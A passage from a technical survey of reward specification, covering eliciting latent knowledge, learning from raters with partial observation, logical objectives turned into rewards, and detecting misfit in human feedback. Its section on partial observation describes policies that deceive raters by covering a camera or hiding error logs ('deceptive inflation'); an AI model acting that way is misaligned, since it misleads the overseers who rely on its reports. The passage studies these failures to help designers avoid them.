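The objective here is expressible, since the honest reporter achieves the lowest loss, but it is not identifiable, because a dishonest reporter achieves the same loss. More examples of the same kind would not separate the two, so Christiano and colleagues look for richer data or for ways to make training prefer the honest reporter. One proposal that received an honourable mention in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. This would penalise the human simulator, which gives the same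 answers whether the diamond is safe or has been stolen behind a hacked camera. However, a reporter whose answers varied with some irrelevant difference between the two situations could also be rewarded.

Christiano and colleagues don't show that training would find the human simulator. They reject this method because training might find it, and they require a method to work in every plausible case.

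### Raters who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when people compare recordings and training treats their choices as if they had seen everything. A rater who sees record o assigns a probability B(h | o) to each history h that might have produced it, and tends to choose the record with the higher expected return. If each history produces only one record, training learns the following in place of the true return G:

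$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \sum_{h'} B(h' \mid O(h))\, G(h')$$

Suppose the diamond's survival is worth 10, a visible theft 0, and a theft hidden by a picture of the diamond −10, because nobody calls the police. A rater who sees a diamond on the video is 90% sure that it is real, so the rater's expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Guarding the diamond fails visibly one time in twenty. The system can also request an inspection, which subtracts 1 from the value and shows the rater what is on the pedestal.

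| Policy | True expected return | Expected return to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Guard it and pay for an inspection | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Cover the lens | −10 | 8 |

Without inspections, training favours covering the lens. Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", meaning that one policy scores higher with the rater than another and the rater also overestimates it more. With inspections available, training favours paying for one, although guarding alone is better. They call this "overjustification", because the system gives up true return to correct the rater's underestimate. They prove that if each history produces only one record, any policy that the rater ranks best but that is not truly optimal shows at least one of these faults when compared with a truly optimal policy that the rater would not rank best.

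In their own examples, an assistant installs software and the rater reads a log. The assistant can hide error messages, or it can prove that an installation worked by producing long logs that the rater would rather not read.

Knowing exactly what the rater sees and believes doesn't always help. Without inspections, the rater's choices show only that a video of a diamond is worth 8 more than a video of an empty pedestal. This difference fits the true values, 10 for the real diamond and −10 for the picture, but it also fits 7 and 17, since 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 17 = 8. The best policy under the second pair of values is to cover the lens, and no number of comparisons can rule that pair out.

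In general, Lang and colleagues show that a return function fits the rater's choices exactly when it equals G plus a constant plus some element of

$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma.$$

The first set, ker B, contains changes to the values of histories that leave the rater's expected values unchanged. The second, im Γ, contains changes that some reward on individual states could produce. If zero is the only element in both sets, the rater's choices determine the return up to a constant.

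Inspections remove the ambiguity in the vault. Comparing an inspected diamond with an inspected empty pedestal shows that the diamond is worth 10 more, so the picture must be worth −10 to make the average 8, and the rater never has to see it. But this relies on the 90% figure. A designer who assumed 80% would calculate that the picture is worth 0, no worse than a visible theft. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the return.

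They also trained policies on the choices of simulated raters in four versions of the software task. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the raters' beliefs found it in three versions, though they attribute one of these successes to luck because the return was still ambiguous.

### What a designer can check

With a finite model of the environment, a computer can search for histories that no signal can separate. It starts with every pair of possible starting states that look the same. It then keeps adding every pair that two histories could reach in one more step while still producing the same record. If it finds a pair of states with different values, no reward based on those records can separate the histories that led there. A model with 1,000 states has at most a million pairs to check.

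The other conditions are also easy to check in a small model. For decoupled feedback, the designer counts the places from which the agent can observe each state's reward. For raters, the return is unambiguous if the matrix product BΓ has the same rank as Γ, although the number of rows in Γ can grow exponentially with history length.

Showing that the video can't express the objective takes much less knowledge than showing that it can. One realistic way to fool the camera is enough, and a designer can often think of one without a formal model. Ruling out every such trick would require a model that includes everything the system might do to its sensors, and nobody has such a model of the real world. Adding cameras makes deception harder, and Christiano and colleagues support using many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on this because a sophisticated enough plan might fool every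 sensor.

The rater's beliefs are also hard to specify. Lang and colleagues point out that people don't form beliefs about the complete state of a complex environment, and suggest modelling what they believe about the features that matter to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach, allowing for people who see only part of what happened and people who see everything but can't work out the relevant features. In the vault example, the designer would need to know only how likely the rater thinks it is that the diamond is safe, but for every video the system could produce.

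## Turning logical goals into rewards, from 2014

Some objectives are hard to express as rewards, even when the training signal can depend on everything that matters, because they concern what happens in the long run. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can state many of these objectives exactly. Realizability checks on LTL formulas treat the environment as an opponent, but if the environment is random, the natural objective is to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. A designer who doesn't know the environment's probabilities will usually turn to reinforcement learning, which needs a reward. The formula and the reward are both exact mathematical objects, so researchers can prove whether the reward matches the formula.

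### From a formula to a reward

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the recipe that most work in this area follows:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts the sequences satisfying it.
2. Combine the automaton with the environment, so that each state records both the situation of the agent and the state of the automaton.
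3. Attach rewards to the transitions of this combined model, so that a high return roughly corresponds to acceptance.
4. Run an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience.

For the task of visiting a coffee machine and then an office, the automaton needs three states: "no coffee yet", "has coffee" and "done". A Markov reward function on the combined model can then reward the agent for reaching the office only if it has coffee. In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced automata that output rewards in this way, called "reward machines".

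Many formulas describe behaviour that never ends, so acceptance can't depend on the last step. A Rabin automaton accepts or rejects an endless run based on which states keep recurring. It has one or more pairs of sets of states, (G₁, B₁), (G₂, B₂) and so on. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits Gᵢ infinitely often and Bᵢ only finitely often.

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, turned this condition directly into rewards. For each pair, they defined

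$$W_i(s) = \begin{cases} w_G > 0 & \text{if } s \in G_i \\ w_B < 0 & \text{if } s \in B_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and ran the learning algorithm once per pair. Their main theorem said that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then maximising the discounted reward for at least one of the pairs will find such a policy, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty w_B is large enough. They demonstrated the method on a grid world and a network of traffic intersections.

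### A proxy inside a theorem

The theorem is false. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives two counterexamples, each small enough to check by hand.

One example is a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner, the opposite corner is a trap, and the other two cells are safe. The objective is to eventually stay in one safe cell forever, without ever entering the trap. In each cell the agent can rest or go. Going moves it to the neighbour in the same row with probability p and to the neighbour in the same column otherwise. The agent can succeed with certainty by going once and then resting wherever it lands.

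The Rabin automaton for this objective has two pairs, one for each safe cell. Under the reward for the first cell, settling in the second is no better than falling into the trap. An agent that lands in the second cell therefore does best by moving on. If p is 1/2, it then has an even chance of returning to the start or entering the trap. Its overall chance V of reaching the first cell satisfies

$$V = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12\, V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \tfrac23.$$

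The reward for the second cell gives the same result. Both trained policies fail a third of the time, although the agent could succeed every time.

The signal class in this method contains one reward for each pair, and none of them expresses the objective. Each uses a proxy, settling in one particular safe cell, when the objective allows either. A reward of 1 in either safe cell would have worked here, but the method does not include it. Sadigh and colleagues recommended checking afterwards whether each learned policy satisfies the formula, which would catch both failures. But a designer who trusted the theorem would then conclude that no policy can succeed with certainty, or that the penalty was still too small. Hahn and colleagues report that a 2015 extension of the method, by Hiromoto and Ushio, can also fail to find the best policy.

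The other counterexample needs only one pair, and its B set is empty. The agent must see a green cell infinitely often and never enter a blue one. One action guarantees this. Another risks failure but leads to more frequent green cells if it succeeds, and the reward favours this riskier action whenever its chance of success is above one half. The formula requires only that green keep recurring, whereas the reward also depends on how often it recurs. For example, a policy certain to see green every ten steps earns 0.1 per step, while a policy with an even chance of seeing it at every step or never again earns 0.5 on average.

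### The repair

Hahn and colleagues changed both the automaton and the reward. A Büchi automaton accepts a run that takes transitions from a single accepting set infinitely often. To cover every LTL formula, such an automaton sometimes has to guess, so they used a "limit-deterministic" version, which makes all its guesses before the first accepting transition. The agent makes the guess as an extra action. In the four-cell grid, it can wait until it has landed in a safe cell and then commit to staying there, whereas the earlier method had to choose a cell before the agent moved.

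To stop the reward from counting how often accepting transitions occur, they added an absorbing state, one that the agent can never leave. Each accepting transition leads there with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the agent's only aim is to reach it. After k accepting transitions, it has got there with probability

$$1 - \zeta^k.$$

If accepting transitions go on forever, this value approaches 1 whether they happen at every step or every ten steps. The certain policy in the last example now scores 1, and the gamble scores 0.5.

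A run that makes only k accepting transitions still earns some reward, but at most k(1 − ζ), which is small when k is small and ζ is close to 1. Hahn and colleagues prove that when ζ is above some threshold, the best-scoring policy is the one most likely to satisfy the formula. The threshold depends on the gap δ between the success probabilities of the best policy and the next best, and on the largest expected number f of accepting transitions before a policy settles into its long-run behaviour. Any ζ with (1 − ζ)f < δ is high enough. But δ and f depend on the transition probabilities, which the designer doesn't know. Alur and colleagues call this the main drawback of the approach, and say that in practice people pick a large default value for ζ.

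If some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, any ζ works in theory, but the choice can still matter in practice. Hahn and colleagues tested a model with two chains of states, one that has many accepting transitions but ends in failure, and another that has none until it ends in success. At ζ = 0.5, twenty accepting transitions reach the absorbing state with probability 0.999999, which Q-learning can't reliably distinguish from 1. With a low ζ, Q-learning rated the chains equally, and a policy that chose between them at random succeeded half the time. As ζ approached 1, the success rate jumped to 100%. They ran the method on 21 models, including both counterexamples and the two environments from the 2014 paper. A model checker with full access to each model confirmed the success probabilities the algorithm had learned.

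The agent may take a long time to reach the absorbing state, so training needs long episodes. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) adds earlier rewards to address this. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors instead of an absorbing state. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ₁ and discounts later rewards by γ₁, while other states give no reward and discount by γ₂, which is closer to 1. If γ₂ were exactly 1, k visits to accepting states would give a total reward of 1 − γ₁ᵏ, the same formula as before with γ₁ in place of ζ. The discount factors again have to be high enough for the environment. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020)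 adapts the idea to games against an opponent, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses limit-deterministic automata.

### Why discounting cannot express "eventually"

The absorbing state reduces every LTL formula to the single objective of eventually reaching a particular state. Alur and colleagues proved that discounted rewards can't express even this objective if the same reward has to work for all transition probabilities. They call a translation "optimality-preserving" if it produces a reward from only the states, actions, labels and formula, and every policy that is optimal for the reward is also optimal for the formula, whatever the transition probabilities.

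Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a target, multiplied by γ for each step it takes to get there. It can choose a gamble that arrives at the next step with probability 0.6 and otherwise never arrives. Or it can choose a route that is certain to arrive eventually, with a probability p of arriving at each step. The route's score is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \gamma^n p\,(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{\gamma p}{1 - \gamma(1-p)}.$$

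| Discount factor γ | Route's chance per step, p | Score of the gamble | Score of the certain route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.083 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.599 | 0.909 |
| 0.999 | 0.0001 | 0.599 | 0.091 |

With γ = 0.9, the reward ranks the gamble above the route, although the route is more likely to reach the target eventually. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects this, but the problem returns if the route is slower. For any γ below 1, the route's score falls towards zero as p does, so the translation fails when p is small enough.

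Making the reward depend on the complete history doesn't help, because Alur and colleagues' proof covers every discounted reward with bounded values. An agent that never reaches the target because it waits forever must get a return lower by some margin ε than an agent that goes straight there. Because of discounting, all rewards after some step t together are worth less than half of ε. Suppose the waiting agent does reach the target eventually, but almost certainly after step t. Its first t steps look the same as waiting forever, so its return is still lower. The direct path can then have a small chance of failure and still get the higher return, even though waiting is now the better choice. A similar proof works for "never enter an unsafe state".

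Abel and colleagues found this problem with using a single reward for several environments. A designer who knows something about the environment can avoid it. In the example, a designer who knows that the route's chance per step is at least 0.0015 can use γ = 0.999, which then ranks the two options correctly.

### Averages and "infinitely often"

Another way to score a policy is by its average reward per step in the long run, which gives later rewards as much weight as earlier ones. A reward machine with two states can then express "eventually reach the target". The reward is 0 per step until the agent arrives and 1 per step after that, so the average equals the probability of arriving. The gamble scores 0.6 and every certain route scores 1, however slow it is. Alur and colleagues give a similar machine for "never enter an unsafe state".

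A goal that must be met infinitely often is harder to turn into a reward. Suppose a robot has to keep returning to its charger. One policy returns every 1,000 steps without fail. Another has a 90% chance of reaching a position where it recharges at every step, and a 10% chance of never recharging again. A reward of 1 per visit averages 0.001 per step for the reliable policy and 0.9 for the gamble, so it favors the policy that might fail. A machine with memory could instead give 1 per step and pause after 100 steps without a visit, but the reliable policy would still average only about 0.1. A longer timer has the same problem when the gaps between visits are longer.

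Alur and colleagues proved that every finite machine fails in some environment if it receives only labels such as "at the charger" and has to work for any set of environment states. Without visits to the charger, the machine must eventually repeat a cycle of its own states. If visits are rare enough, this cycle determines the average reward, so rarely returning yields almost the same average as never returning. They left open whether a machine designed for a known set of environment states could succeed.

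Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that every LTL formula can be translated into a long-run average reward. They first showed that the reward needs some memory. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, visiting once gives the same long-run average as never visiting, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. A machine that tracks whether the number of visits is "none", "one" or "more than one" solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 per step while the count is one.

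Their general machine stores the state of the automaton and every transition the agent has seen. From these transitions, it computes which closed loops would satisfy the formula if the agent stayed in them forever, and it selects one action for each state in such a loop. It gives a reward of 1 for every step in which the agent follows the loop. If the agent deviates, the reward is 0 until the agent discovers a new transition. The robot that recharges every 1,000 steps now receives 1 on every step, including the 999 away from the charger, so its average reward is 1, compared with 0.9 for the gamble.

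The machine can be impractically large because it needs a separate state for each possible set of transitions, and 100 possible transitions give about 10³⁰ sets. A designer who knows which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, can use a machine about as small as the automaton. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also translates such goals into average rewards, for environments where the agent can get from any state to any other.

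### Expressible, but with no deadline for learning it

Even if a reward expresses an objective, an agent may not be able to learn the objective in a known amount of time. Under the usual standard, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the designer must be able to calculate how many samples will be enough for an algorithm to produce a nearly optimal policy with high probability, given the numbers of states and actions and the desired accuracy and confidence. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL objective is learnable in this sense if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the target within 1,000 steps" is therefore learnable, but "eventually reach the target" and "never enter an unsafe state" are not.

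Their argument uses two environments that differ in one respect. In the first, one button leads to the target with probability p per press and the other leads to a dead end with probability p. In the second, the buttons are swapped. Otherwise a press does nothing. The agent can tell the environments apart only after a press has had some effect, and the chance of seeing this in N presses is at most

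$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With a million presses and p equal to one in a billion, this is about 0.1%. The agent would almost always have to guess, and a wrong guess means it never reaches the target. No fixed N is enough for every p.

Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for safety objectives. If an action has no chance of causing an accident, repeating it forever is safe, but if the chance is one in a billion each time, an accident is eventually certain. A tiny error in the estimated probability can therefore change a policy's value from 1 to 0.

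Discounted rewards avoid this because they give so little weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 66 is worth less than 0.01 in total. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves more generally that an objective is PAC-learnable if runs that agree for long enough always have nearly equal values. Discounted reward machines and the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues both meet this condition. But the same property prevents discounted rewards from expressing "eventually". In their 2021 paper, Yang and colleagues say the methods of Hahn and Bozkurt use relaxed objectives that match the LTL objective only in a limit that training can't reach. With any fixed parameter, then, the agent learns a proxy, which may or may not have the same best policy as the formula.

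Le and colleagues get a weaker guarantee for the original objective by running a standard algorithm for discounted rewards in rounds. In round k, they set the discount factor to 1 − 1/k, the permitted error to 1/k and the permitted chance of failure to 1/k². The failure chances add up to about 1.64 over all rounds, so the algorithm almost surely fails only finitely often. In any particular environment, the discount factor eventually becomes high enough, and from some round onwards every policy is optimal, but the designer can't tell when that round has arrived.

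These are worst-case results, and Alur and colleagues note that many of the methods work well in experiments. A designer who knows a lower bound on the relevant probabilities can recover a guarantee. The designer can also put a deadline in the objective, though this may change which policy is best. Within 1,000 steps, a route with a 0.01 chance of success per step almost certainly reaches the goal, but one with a 0.0001 chance does so less than 10% of the time, so the gamble with a 60% chance becomes the right choice. Setting a deadline makes the designer accept that trade-off explicitly, whereas with a discount factor it would go unnoticed.

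### What a reward machine cannot remember

A reward machine usually depends on a hand-written labelling function that reports events such as "at the office". Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, point out that without suitable labels the machine can't represent even some Markov rewards. For example, if no label distinguishes a particular location, the machine can't reward the agent for reaching it. Their version uses conditions on the state itself, such as whether a coordinate lies in a certain range.

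Ordinary reward machines also can't produce random rewards, such as the price of ore in a fluctuating market. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), a longer version of a 2022 paper, lets each transition give a random reward. This matters mainly when an algorithm has to infer the machine from experience, because it may otherwise find no machine that fits the noisy rewards, or build a huge one that encodes the noise. The average reward is enough to express a goal, since Corazza and colleagues prove that two machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policy.

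A more basic limit is that a finite-state machine can't count without bound. Suppose a robot may take any number of boxes off a shelf and must then put the same number back. A machine with ten states must be in the same state for at least two of the eleven possible counts from 0 to 10, so it can't treat those two cases differently afterward. A machine with more states can count higher, but still only up to some fixed number.

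*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) removes this limit by letting the machine store variables. In the box example, the machine would add 1 to a stored number for each box taken and subtract 1 for each box returned. Other extensions use counters or a stack. In one experiment, an agent in a grid world read a number N from 1 to 10 and later had to visit a certain square N times. Agents using the new machines learned the task for every N, while agents using machines with counters failed above 3, the largest value the machines' designers had defined. In another experiment, agents that couldn't see the machine's memory did not learn reliably, because the same action in the same place sometimes earned a reward and sometimes a penalty.

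These experiments show that stored variables make such tasks easier to specify. They don't test unbounded counting, because N never exceeded 10 and an ordinary reward machine with enough states could have expressed the same task. With unbounded counts, the combined model can have infinitely many states, and the standard proof that Q-learning converges to an optimal policy no longer applies.

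## Finding from human feedback that no candidate reward fits, from 2018

A designer who can't write a goal as a formula can ask people to correct the system or compare its outputs, then fit a reward to their feedback. The fitting procedure returns a reward even if no candidate is suitable. But the feedback sometimes contains evidence of a bad fit, so the designer may be able to find the problem before training a policy on that reward.

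### Corrections that look clumsy

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee, and its candidate rewards depend only on the cup's height above the table. Someone pushes the arm away from their body. The push happens to lower the cup slightly, so the robot wrongly infers that the person wants the cup lower.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, reduced this kind of error by comparing each push with the easiest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If u is the actual push, u* the easiest one and k the number of directions in which a person can push, the robot estimates how rational the person appears:

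$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

This is the β of the Boltzmann model. Suppose a person's push in two dimensions goes 1 unit down and 0.5 units sideways. Pushing 1 unit straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so the estimate of β is 2/(2 × 0.25) = 4. If the person pushes 3 units sideways instead of 0.5, the estimate falls to about 0.11. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would have little reason to push that far sideways.

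The robot then converts the estimate into a probability w that the correction concerns a feature it models. This conversion is based on earlier corrections whose purpose the researchers knew. The robot multiplies its usual update by w, so a push that those features explain poorly barely changes its reward.

To test the estimate, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed arm to change its distance from the table, its distance from them, or the tilt of the cup. Afterwards they calculated β̂ as if the robot knew only some of these features. Pushes aimed at a missing feature gave values near zero, significantly lower than pushes aimed at a known one (p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at a missing feature also changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned preferences that the people did not have.

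In a second study, 12 people corrected the robot while it was learning. When the robot lacked the feature they cared about, it ended closer to the desired behaviour with the new method than with ordinary learning (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did not differ detectably. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but didn't think the robot understood the task any better. This makes sense because the method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing without identifying the missing feature.

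Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to complete demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint probability over β and the feature weights θ, and gives a demonstration x with feature totals Φ(x) a probability proportional to

$$e^{-\beta\,\theta^{\top}\Phi(x)}.$$

Here θ describes a cost, so lower totals are better. The robot can raise a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. The weights in θ must have a fixed overall size, because doubling them all and halving β would give the same probabilities.

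Twelve people guided the arm from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, β was high for the right weights in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature described, β was low for every candidate.

Two other tests went less well. In one, the person was in a different position, and some of the paths that avoided their body also avoided the laptop. A demonstration of such a path made the robot confident that the laptop was what mattered. In the other, people had to keep the cup close to the table. They lowered it gradually, but the best-scoring path drops to the table at once, so a single demonstration looked poorly explained even though the robot had the right feature. Only all 12 demonstrations together pointed clearly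 to that feature.

A low β can thus mean either a missing feature or a clumsy demonstrator. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a more expressive set of candidates can explain almost any single input, so a misfit may become visible only after many varied inputs. Adding features, the natural response to a misfit, can therefore make later misfits harder to detect.

### Options the person never had

A reward can also fit the feedback well but still be wrong if the robot is mistaken about what else the person could have done. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two packs will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

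If the person picks something outside the assumed set of options, the robot can immediately detect that its assumption is wrong and switch to some safe behaviour. In the peanut case, the choice is inside the set, so the robot gets no warning.

Freedman and colleagues simulated such mistakes in grid worlds containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path available to them, and the robot inferred a reward from it using the wrong set of options. The loss below is how much less return the robot got than one using the right set.

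| Could the person choose the best path? | Options the robot assumed | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some of the person's, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's, plus others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's, plus others | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every case, and the last mean reflects a few very large losses, the largest of which was 24.7. These can happen when the person picks the least bad of several poor paths, but that path is the worst in the set the robot assumes the person chose from. The robot then infers roughly the opposite of what the person wants.

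A small, realistic mistake can also hurt the robot's performance. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal square, because people think of a "goal" as the place where you stop. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava altogether, and lost 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. A larger set is more likely to include something worse than what the person did, which makes a complete reversal less likely. In the peanut example, though, the robot's set was already too large, and only adding an even worse pack would have helped.

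### A sum that has to be zero

For language models, the feedback usually consists of comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between two responses to a prompt, the designer fits a reward model to their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards responses that score well. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response y to response y′ is

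$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}}.$$

Dividing this by the probability of the opposite choice and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds, which equal the difference in reward:

$$\log\frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)} = r(y) - r(y')$$

Now go round a loop of three responses, A, B and C. The log-odds add up to

$$\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + \big(r(B)-r(C)\big) + \big(r(C)-r(A)\big) = 0.$$

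Every reward appears once with each sign, so the sum is zero whatever the rewards are. Conversely, if the log-odds are known for every pair and sum to zero around every triple, some reward fits them all. The designer can set r(A) to 0 and give every other response a reward equal to its log-odds against A.

Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each comparison has log-odds of log 2, so the sum around the cycle is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. No reward fits, because reward differences around a cycle must sum to zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these proportions as its opening example. The best available reward gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split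 each time, so its average log loss per comparison is about 0.057 higher than that of predicting the true proportions. Each person's ranking is consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the designer pools their answers.

Preferences can fail the test even when a reward ranks the options correctly. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.6, the log-odds around the loop sum to about 0.41 instead of zero. No reward predicts those exact proportions, but one that ranks A above B above C agrees with every majority.

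### How often majorities go round in circles

A designer who only needs the reward to agree with majority preferences can use a weaker test. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no exact ties, such a reward exists if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle, a loop in which a majority prefers each response to the next.

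It is enough to check each group of three responses for a loop. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a shorter loop. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. The same argument shortens any longer loop, so ten responses require 120 checks.

With three responses, there are six possible rankings, and Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of all ways to divide a population among them produce a cycle. The chance grows quickly with the number of responses n. For three or more labellers, they prove that it is at least

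$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. They assume that each labeller independently draws a complete ranking of the responses. In one version of the theorem, all rankings are equally likely. In the other, each response has a weight λ between two fixed bounds, and a labeller fills the ranking from the top, choosing among the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. The constants in this version depend on the bounds and the number of labellers.

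In the second version, a reward still describes the population perfectly, because a labeller ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward log λ. The cycles come from sampling only a few labellers, and for any fixed set of responses with different weights they disappear as the number of labellers grows. The theorem is mainly a reason for designers not to treat the majorities of a few labellers as the preferences of everyone.

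A cycle also needn't affect which response is best. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. A reward that ranks the fourth highest is enough to choose the best response. However, they prove that, under the same assumptions, such an overall winner also becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labellers, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n.

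### What richer features expose

Counting loops this way assumes that the reward model can give each response a different reward. A typical reward model first turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the reward from that, so two responses with the same embedding must get the same reward.

Dong and colleagues split the loss of such a model into two parts. Let p be the proportion of people who prefer one response to another, p̃ the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the model, and q the model's prediction. The extra loss from predicting q when the truth is p is

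$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Averaged over pairs, the total excess loss is then

$$\underbrace{E\big[D(p\,\|\,\tilde p)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{E\big[D(\tilde p\,\|\,q)\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}.$$

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same, while the agreement cost comes from preferences that the model can detect but its reward doesn't match.

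In their example, the three responses in the loop, A, B and C, have the features (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A model that reads only the first number can't distinguish A from C. B loses to A two thirds of the time and beats C two thirds of the time, so when A and C are treated as the same, every comparison is an even split. The model fits those even splits exactly, so the whole excess of 0.057 is embedding loss. Reading both numbers separates the responses and removes the embedding loss, but it also exposes the loop, so the agreement cost rises from 0 to 0.057 and the total excess stays the same.

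The sum round a loop also gives a minimum for the agreement cost. If S is the sum for a random triple and κ the smallest value of p̃(1 − p̃) among its three pairs, Dong and colleagues prove that

$$\text{agreement cost} \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{18}\,E\big[\kappa\,S^2\big],$$

as long as the reward's predictions are no more extreme than the proportions the model can see. A designer who has measured those proportions can calculate this minimum without training a reward model.

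They tested the split on simulated data and three sets of human preferences: joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings (Sushi) and judgements of chatbot replies (MT-Bench). They grouped the items using features from pretrained text encoders and gave each group one score. On all three, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they used more feature dimensions. The pattern also held for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

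Dong and colleagues report that the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, and conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse. However, if the larger set of features includes the smaller one, a model can ignore the additions and compute the same rewards as before, so its lowest achievable loss can't rise. Any increase must come from something else, such as incomplete fitting or the theorem's limits on the reward. In the DPO experiments, the policy stayed fixed as the features changed, so it couldn't adapt. A rising agreement cost is evidence of disagreement in the data, but it isn't in itself a reason to choose less rich features.

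They also studied repeated training, in which each round updates the features and the reward and shifts the data towards high-scoring responses. They proved that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall between rounds. The process can settle only when all the responses still in use have the same reward. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss rose.

### Disagreement without a loop

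Comparisons can pass the cycle test and still lead to a reward the designer wouldn't want. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Its users compare responses with and without information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Most users have high incomes and prefer the response without it, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out.

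Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of users, worth −1 to each, and is worth 10 to each of the other 20%. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so a designer who wants to maximise average benefit should include it. The comparisons show only that 80% prefer to leave it out. Preferences between just two responses can't form a loop, and a reward difference of log 4 fits the data perfectly. If the information were worth only 2 to that 20%, its average value would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same.

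Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the objective, a ranking by average benefit, from these comparisons, even with unlimited samples. Numerical ratings would be enough if people gave their true values, because minimizing squared error on the ratings recovers their mean.

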